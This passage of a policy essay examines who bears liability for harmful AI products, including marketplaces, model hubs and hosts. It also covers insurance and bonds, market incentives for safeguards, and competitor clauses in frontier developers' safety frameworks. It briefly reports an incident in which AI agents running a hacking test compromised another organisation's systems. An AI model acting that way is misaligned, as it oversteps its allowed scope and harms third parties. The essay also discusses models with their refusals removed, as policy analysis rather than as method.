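| Distributor | The user can't identify a liable party in the EU, and the distributor doesn't name one, or its own supplier, within a month | The marketplace, if it resells the assistant itself |
| Online platform | As for a distributor, but only if an average consumer would think that the platform, or a seller under its control, supplied the product | The marketplace, if its listing gives that impression |

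This list works better for physical products, such as the talking bear, than for downloads. A bear usually has an importer or passes through a warehouse, but a claim over the home-repair assistant may depend on whether the marketplace's page clearly presents the four-person firm as the seller. If it does, the marketplace may owe nothing. Member states may set up funds to compensate victims when the liable companies are insolvent or no longer exist, but they don't have to.

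A cautious marketplace could require every foreign seller to appoint an EU representative. That would give users someone to sue, although the representative might have as few assets as the seller. It would also add a fixed cost that a large seller could easily afford but a new four-person firm might not.

### American rulings on Amazon

If the user lives in the United States, the marketplace's liability depends largely on state law. Courts have worked out the rules mostly in cases about goods that independent sellers offered on Amazon.

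| Case | What happened | Ruling on Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Stiner (Ohio Supreme Court, 2020) | An 18-year-old died after taking caffeine powder that the seller had shipped | Not a supplier under Ohio's law |
| Bolger (California appeal court, 2020) | A laptop battery that Amazon had stored and shipped exploded | Can be strictly liable |
| Loomis (California appeal court, 2021) | A hoverboard that the seller had shipped caught fire | Can be strictly liable |
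| McMillan (Texas Supreme Court, 2021) | A toddler swallowed a battery from a remote control that Amazon had stored and shipped | Not a seller, because it never owned the remote |

The California judges considered what Amazon did. It stood between buyer and seller, took the payment, and could press sellers to make their products safer. The Texas judges considered who owned the goods, as their state's statute required. A software marketplace usually takes the payment and delivers the file without owning the product, so the injured user would have a reasonable argument in California and a weak one in Texas or Ohio.

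In another case, Oberdorf, a dog lead snapped back and blinded a woman in one eye, and neither she nor Amazon could find the company that had sold the lead. In 2019, a panel of federal appeal judges held that Amazon was a seller under Pennsylvania law, partly because victims might otherwise have nobody to sue. The full court set that decision aside to rehear the case, but the parties settled before it could rule.

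American courts also have to decide whether software is a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother's product liability claims against the companion app Character.AI go ahead to the extent they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas its chatbots expressed. The home-repair firm would presumably argue that the assistant's wrong answer was an idea, not part of the design.

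### Section 230 and model hosts

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 gives online services an additional defence. Courts may not treat a service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. The protection doesn't cover anyone who helped create or develop the information.

A model hub has the best claim to this protection, because a lawsuit over its failure to remove an uploaded file resembles the many suits over users' posts that courts have dismissed. An inference host is in a weaker position because its own machines produce the harmful answer. It could reply that it only ran the software, since the uploader supplied the model and the user supplied the question. In a 2023 Supreme Court hearing about YouTube, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that text generated by AI might not qualify for protection, but the court didn't decide the point.

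Marketplaces have had less success with Section 230 when customers sued them over physical goods. In the Bolger case, the court held that the claim was about Amazon's role in supplying a faulty battery, not about the words in the listing. That distinction is harder to draw for a model file, which is both the product and information that the uploader provided. A host could therefore argue that a claim over the file is a claim over published information. No federal appeals court appears to have settled whether that argument holds.

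European law gives hosts more limited protection from liability. A host generally isn't liable for illegal material it doesn't know about, but it has to act once it finds out. The Product Liability Directive's rule for platforms covers only those where consumers buy from traders, so it probably doesn't apply to a hub that offers free downloads. Stronger liability would give hubs a reason to test popular models, but it could also lead them to turn away researchers and students.

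### Regulating the firms that modify models

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) compares three ways to control the risks from modified models. Governments could regulate the firms that modify them, require upstream developers to reduce the risks, or rely on voluntary guidance and ordinary liability law.

Under direct regulation, an authority could require the four-person firm itself to register, document its changes or test the new model, and could forbid it to fine-tune on material about chemical weapons. But there are many such firms. Williams and colleagues note that one Microsoft service, which lets organisations adapt OpenAI's models, grew from more than 1,000 customers to more than 18,000 during 2023. A small firm pays about as much as a large one to test the same model, but has fewer sales to spread the cost over. Some small firms would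 leave the market, which would strengthen the large ones, and others would ignore the rules because they didn't expect anyone to check.

Upstream developers are fewer and richer. A law could require them to check their customers' identities, monitor fine-tuning and allow for later improvements when they assess a model's risks. That allowance may need to be large. In one set of experiments described in the paper, most of the improvements made after training raised test scores more than using five times as much computation in training would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

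Most of these duties are impractical once a developer has published the weights. A developer held responsible for whatever others do with its model may decide not to publish it, or may forbid modifications. Independent researchers would then lose access, and small firms would depend more on the largest companies. Closer monitoring would also mean keeping more records of customers' conversations.

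Guidance and liability law avoid these costs. But under ordinary negligence law, an injured person must prove that the firm failed to take reasonable care, and most of the evidence is on the firm's computers. Courts also develop new rules slowly.

Williams and colleagues recommend publishing guidance now and including modification risks in any regulation of upstream developers. They would regulate modifiers directly only if serious harms continued. For that stage, they sketch a test that covers only modified versions of models the law already regulates. A modifier would meet the test if it knowingly made a significant change to the safeguards, or had other reasons to believe it might have raised the risk to an unacceptable level. It would then have to register and show either that the risk was acceptable or that it had reduced the risk.

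This test fits the danger better than a computing threshold because it would cover someone who deliberately strips a regulated model's refusals in an afternoon. But it would miss many makers of specialist models who weaken refusals without noticing, and it would miss most small models if the law regulated only frontier models.

The case for waiting rests partly on a lack of evidence. Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verified cases in which a modified model caused concrete harm, and suggest the causal link may be hard to prove. But *Video Deepfake Abuse* identified fine-tuned models as a major contributor to misuse. Without registration or incident reports, regulators may not get much of the evidence they are waiting for.

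### Insurance and bonds

Compulsory insurance would ensure that even a poor firm can pay for the harm it causes, which none of these three options does. In the earlier deterrence example, the firm with $50,000 in assets had no financial reason to buy the $40,000 safeguard. An insurer that had to cover the whole $5 million award would charge at least $100,000 a year without the safeguard and much less with it. The firm would then save money by buying the safeguard, and victims could collect from the insurer.

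This works only if the insurer can tell whether the safeguard is in place. Otherwise it must charge careful and careless firms the same premium, and the careful firm gains nothing from its spending. Insurers also have few past claims to estimate the risk from. In January 2026, Verisk, whose standard policy wording many American insurers use, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI.

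A bond is a deposit that a firm loses if it causes harm or breaks the rules. If the firm could lose the bond only through a court award, and the chance of that was 2% a year, the bond would have to be $2 million to make the $40,000 safeguard worth buying. Few four-person firms could raise that much. If a marketplace tested products, caught 30% of violations and kept the bond each time, about $133,000 would be enough. The smaller bond would deter the firm just as well, but it would cover less than 3% of a $5 million injury.

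In 2020, the European Parliament asked for a law requiring operators of high-risk AI to carry insurance. The Commission left this requirement out of its 2022 proposal on AI liability, then withdrew the proposal in 2025. The Product Liability Directive doesn't require insurance either.

Marketplaces can themselves require sellers to carry liability insurance. In 2021, Amazon began requiring at least $1 million of coverage from sellers with more than $10,000 in monthly sales. A marketplace can check a foreign seller's policy before listing its product, which is much easier than collecting a judgment from the seller afterwards. The sales threshold exempts new sellers, though a dangerous product can injure someone before it sells well. A seller can also avoid the rule by selling through its own website, as the maker of the Kumma bear did.

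Compulsory insurance would put some careful firms out of business. A firm that earns $30,000 a year can't pay a $40,000 premium, even if its product is safe and the insurer has overestimated the risk. Large companies can negotiate better terms or cover their own losses, so they would probably gain customers. Lower requirements for low-risk products, such as software that writes up dentists' notes, would reduce this effect, but someone would have to decide which products are low-risk.

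A student who publishes a fine-tuned model for free has no sales revenue to pay an insurance premium. A law could exempt free models, much as the Product Liability Directive exempts non-commercial open-source software. That would protect open research, but it would also exempt most of the people who publish models with their refusals removed. Asking whether the uploader knowingly altered the safeguards would separate the two groups better, although some researchers remove refusals for good reasons. The model hub would usually have to ask this question, because many uploaders are anonymous.

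## Whether competition drives safety down

The law lets most small providers decide how much to spend on safeguards, so safety depends heavily on whether customers reward the careful ones. On the pessimistic view, competition puts careful providers at a disadvantage. Safeguards cost money, and customers either can't see them or don't want them, so a careful provider has to charge more for a product that looks no better than its rivals' and loses business to providers that spend nothing. If careful providers respond by cutting their own spending, the result is a race to the bottom.

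Safeguards cost money, since a filter needs computing power and staff and may turn away honest customers. But some precautions, such as retesting a model after fine-tuning, are cheap, and a seller gains very little by skipping them. The claim about customers is more doubtful because it applies differently in different markets.

### How hidden quality drives out careful sellers

George Akerlof explained the problem of hidden quality in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), using the example of used cars. Owners know whether their cars are faulty, but buyers don't, so buyers offer what an average car is worth. Owners of the best cars won't sell at that price. Once they withdraw, the average car on sale is worse, so buyers offer less and more owners withdraw.

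The same thing could happen with safeguards. Suppose five companies sell otherwise identical tutoring apps for children, and spend $0, $10, $20, $30 and $40 per customer on safeguards. Parents value each dollar of safeguards at $1.40, so they would pay up to $56 extra for the safest app. But they can't tell the apps apart, so they pay for the average level of safeguards.

| Round | Safeguard spending of the apps on sale | Average | What parents will pay for it | Who loses money and leaves |
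|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0, $10, $20, $30, $40 | $20 | $28 | The $30 and $40 apps |
| 2 | $0, $10, $20 | $10 | $14 | The $20 app |
| 3 | $0, $10 | $5 | $7 | The $10 app |
| 4 | $0 | $0 | $0 | Nobody |

If parents valued each dollar of safeguards at $2, they would pay $40 in the first round and all five companies could stay in the market. But an app maker can change what it sells, unlike a car owner. The safest company could stop spending on safeguards, keep charging $40 and keep the money it saved, and so could the others.

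### When repeat business rewards quality

Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler gave an influential answer to this problem in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981). A seller who cheats saves money now but loses returning customers later, so honesty is more profitable if the future profit from those customers exceeds the savings from cheating.

Let $m$ be the yearly profit that an honest seller earns from customers' trust, $s$ the yearly saving from dropping a safeguard, and $r$ the interest rate. Klein and Leffler assumed that cheated customers find out and tell others. To allow for safeguards that customers can't easily check, let $q$ be the yearly rate at which customers discover the cheating and leave for good. Honesty is then worth $m/r$ in today's money, and cheating is worth $(m+s)/(r+q)$. Honesty pays if

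$$m \ge \frac{rs}{q}.$$

With the $40,000 safeguard from the earlier examples and an interest rate of 10%, a profit of $4,000 a year is enough to keep the seller honest if cheating comes to light after a year on average ($q = 1$). If the detection rate is only 2% a year ($q = 0.02$), the seller needs a profit of $200,000 a year, which is everything the firm in the app store example earned.

Reputation therefore works well for faults that users notice, such as arithmetic errors in a host's version of a model, but badly for a safeguard that matters once in a million conversations. Outside testers can partly compensate for this weakness. If consumer groups bought and tested enough toys to raise the discovery rate to 25%, a toymaker with only $16,000 a year in profit would have a reason to keep the safeguard.

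The seller must also plan to stay in business and be unable to start again under a new name. Klein and Leffler argued that sellers can show that they plan to stay by investing in things that lose their value if customers leave, such as a brand, but an anonymous uploader has made no such investment. Investment in a brand may partly explain why established supplement brands did better than lesser-known ones in NOW's vitamin C test.

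### Three kinds of demand

Both theories assume that customers want safety. Some do but can't tell which products are safe. They include people who buy supplements, clinics that use specialist medical models, customers of resellers, borrowers who install loan apps and parents who buy talking bears. A trustworthy label would help them. If parents knew which tutoring app had $40 worth of safeguards, they would pay up to $56 for them, and the safest company could stay in business. The label would have to cover careless sellers too, because careless supplement makers don't apply for certification.

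Other customers are indifferent because somebody else bears the harm. A programmer who installs a safety-stripped model because it is a catalogue's default may have no interest in its lack of refusals. A person who wants to edit holiday photos gains nothing from a filter that stops other users from digitally undressing strangers. Even if these customers read and believed a safety label, they wouldn't pay more for the safer product. The seller needs some other reason to provide it, such as liability or a store's rules.

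Some customers want products without safeguards. They include users of nudification services, people who seek out safety-stripped models, and patients who choose an unlicensed pharmacy because it doesn't ask for a prescription. A safety certificate would only show them which products to avoid. Sellers already offer them the opposite kind of label, such as "uncensored" in a model's name.

One customer can want some safeguards and not others. Someone who buys Viagra from an illegal pharmacy wants safe pills but no prescription check.

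### Competitor clauses in safety frameworks

Careless small providers might also weaken safety at the largest developers. These developers publish safety frameworks describing the safeguards they will put in place before releasing a model with dangerous abilities. Some frameworks let the developer take other companies' models into account when judging marginal risk, the risk that one more model adds. If an attacker can already download an equally capable model with no safeguards, a second one may add little danger.

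OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to lower its own safety requirements if it can rigorously confirm that another frontier developer has released a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but OpenAI could meet it with weak safeguards if the other developer's were even weaker.

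The clause covers "another frontier AI model developer", so a hobbyist who removes a model's refusals wouldn't obviously trigger it, though the developer of a powerful open-weight model might. OpenAI's internal safety group also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models whenever it decides whether safeguards are sufficient, and the framework doesn't apply the three conditions to that judgement.

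Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is more permissive. When Google decides whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, it may consider the abilities and safeguards of any publicly available model. If similar models have few safeguards, according to the framework, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". Google may also judge its security for model weights adequate if it matches what others apply to similar models. These passages don't require Google to stay ahead of its rivals or to announce that it has relaxed anything.

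Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, updated in April 2026, uses comparable outside models mainly to anticipate what a new model can do. One of its tests for the highest risk level is whether releasing the model could "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. A rival's release could in principle lower the rating of Meta's model, because that model would no longer be unique. But if the model could still contribute substantially to the scenario, Meta would have to reduce the risk to moderate before releasing it.

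Meta and OpenAI also limit how much other companies' models can change the baseline for judging risk. OpenAI compares a model's help with biological weapons to the tools available in 2021, and Meta considers what people could do without general-purpose AI. A dangerous ability therefore still counts as dangerous even if a free model already has it.

Anthropic made the largest change. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company had originally promised to pause development and release if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who explained that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic later clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks it should, but this is weaker than a promise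 to pause.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The policy requires Anthropic to publish a comparison with its competitors, and explain how this affected its decision, if it relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead when the industry's overall risk is high. If the marginal risk argument plays a major role, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report.

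The policy also includes commitments that could raise standards. If Anthropic has a clear lead with a model that can automate AI research, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with such models can make that case, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall protection. It will also try to match any competitor's significantly better safeguard if it can do so at similar cost.

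There appears to be no public record of any of the four companies relaxing a safeguard under these provisions. This is fairly good evidence that OpenAI hasn't used its three-condition clause, because using it requires an announcement. It is much weaker evidence for Google, which could give weight to other models without announcing it separately. As of July 2026, Anthropic's policy still described the situation the company feared as one that "has not yet arisen".

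Anthropic's dropped promise is still an example of competition weakening a commitment. But the competitors Anthropic had in mind were other frontier developers, not fine-tuners or resellers. Small providers matter mainly because they spread the strongest open-weight models, often with the refusals removed, which makes it easier to argue that another capable model adds little risk.

### What large developers did in 2026

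As stripped models spread, OpenAI tightened its safeguards on hacking, the area where pressure to loosen them should have been strongest. This is evidence against the idea that small, careless providers drag down the largest developers' safety standards. On 1 September 2026, at about the time that Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the framework's "critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI had delayed parts of the model's development and release to strengthen its protections, and at first it limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

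Astra refused 91.5% of the disguised hacking requests in OpenAI's own test set, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also accepted some disruption to its customers' work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might mistakenly interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. For API customers, a flagged task stops.

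Astra was more capable than earlier models, so it needed stronger safeguards just to keep the risk the same. OpenAI was also responding to an incident in which AI agents running a hacking test had compromised another organisation's systems. After the incident, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back certain larger training runs for longer. Without competitors, it might have waited even longer. The episode shows that a large developer can tighten its safeguards while unrestricted models spread, but competition may still have had an effect.

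Anthropic also limited its strongest hacking model to vetted organisations. Anthropic made its written promise to pause less strict, and Meta replaced an explicit written promise to stop development at the critical level with conditions for continuing it. In practice, however, OpenAI and Anthropic restricted access to their most dangerous products more than before.

Business customers might give providers a reason to keep safeguards. A bank that builds a service on a model has to deal with the consequences when the model fails, so it has more reason than a casual user to ask about safeguards. Even the company that sells a safety-stripped GLM-5.3 offers its business customers some controls, presumably because those customers want them. But there is little public evidence on how much businesses will pay for stronger safeguards, or how often they reject a supplier over weak ones.

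Insurers could reward careful developers with lower premiums, but an insurer that uses Verisk's exclusion clauses has no reason to inspect their safeguards. Its customer, now uninsured, has more reason to inspect them, though a small business may not know what to look for.

### A race or a split market

In a race to the bottom, careful sellers cut their safeguards to keep their customers, so even the best protection on the market gets worse. In a split market, careful and careless sellers serve different customers, so the careful ones can maintain or raise their standards while the careless ones abandon theirs.

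So far, the AI evidence fits a split between stricter and laxer providers better than a general decline in safety. Claude's safeguards withstood the simple techniques that usually defeated GLM-5.3's. When Civitai banned models of real people, users moved the models to other hubs, but Civitai didn't lift the ban to win those users back. The routing company OpenRouter offered almost no uncensored models while Hugging Face hosted thousands. Domain registrars show the same split, since illegal pharmacies move to the ones that tolerate them.

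The split is clearest where customers want the safeguard gone, because they look for sellers who have removed it. Where customers want safety but can't see it, careful and careless sellers are mixed together. Even best-selling supplements often fall short in tests, and a high price doesn't guarantee that a reseller serves the official model. Akerlof's theory predicts this, but these tests don't follow the same sellers over several years, so they can't show whether standards are falling.

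A market in which only some providers are careful still does a lot of harm. When someone uploads a woman's photo to a nudification site, it doesn't help her that careful image generators would have refused it.

A split could also turn into a race if the careless part of the market catches up in ability. Suppose a large developer's safeguards turn away 1,000 would-be attackers a year. If the best model with its safeguards removed is too weak to help 900 of them, the developer's safeguards prevent 900 attacks. If that model improves until it is too weak to help only 100, the developer's safeguards prevent just 100 attacks, while still costing as much money and annoying as many customers. Google DeepMind similarly says of its own framework that some safeguards are worth much less to society unless all the relevant developers adopt them. The best open-weight models are already only months behind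 private ones in hacking, so this is a realistic possibility.

Marginal-risk reasoning would then make the problem worse. If ten developers have equally dangerous models, each can truthfully argue that its model adds little to the risk from the other nine. All ten could relax their safeguards on that basis, even though the total risk is high. Anthropic partly guards against this by promising to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the marginal risk is small, but it could still release the model.
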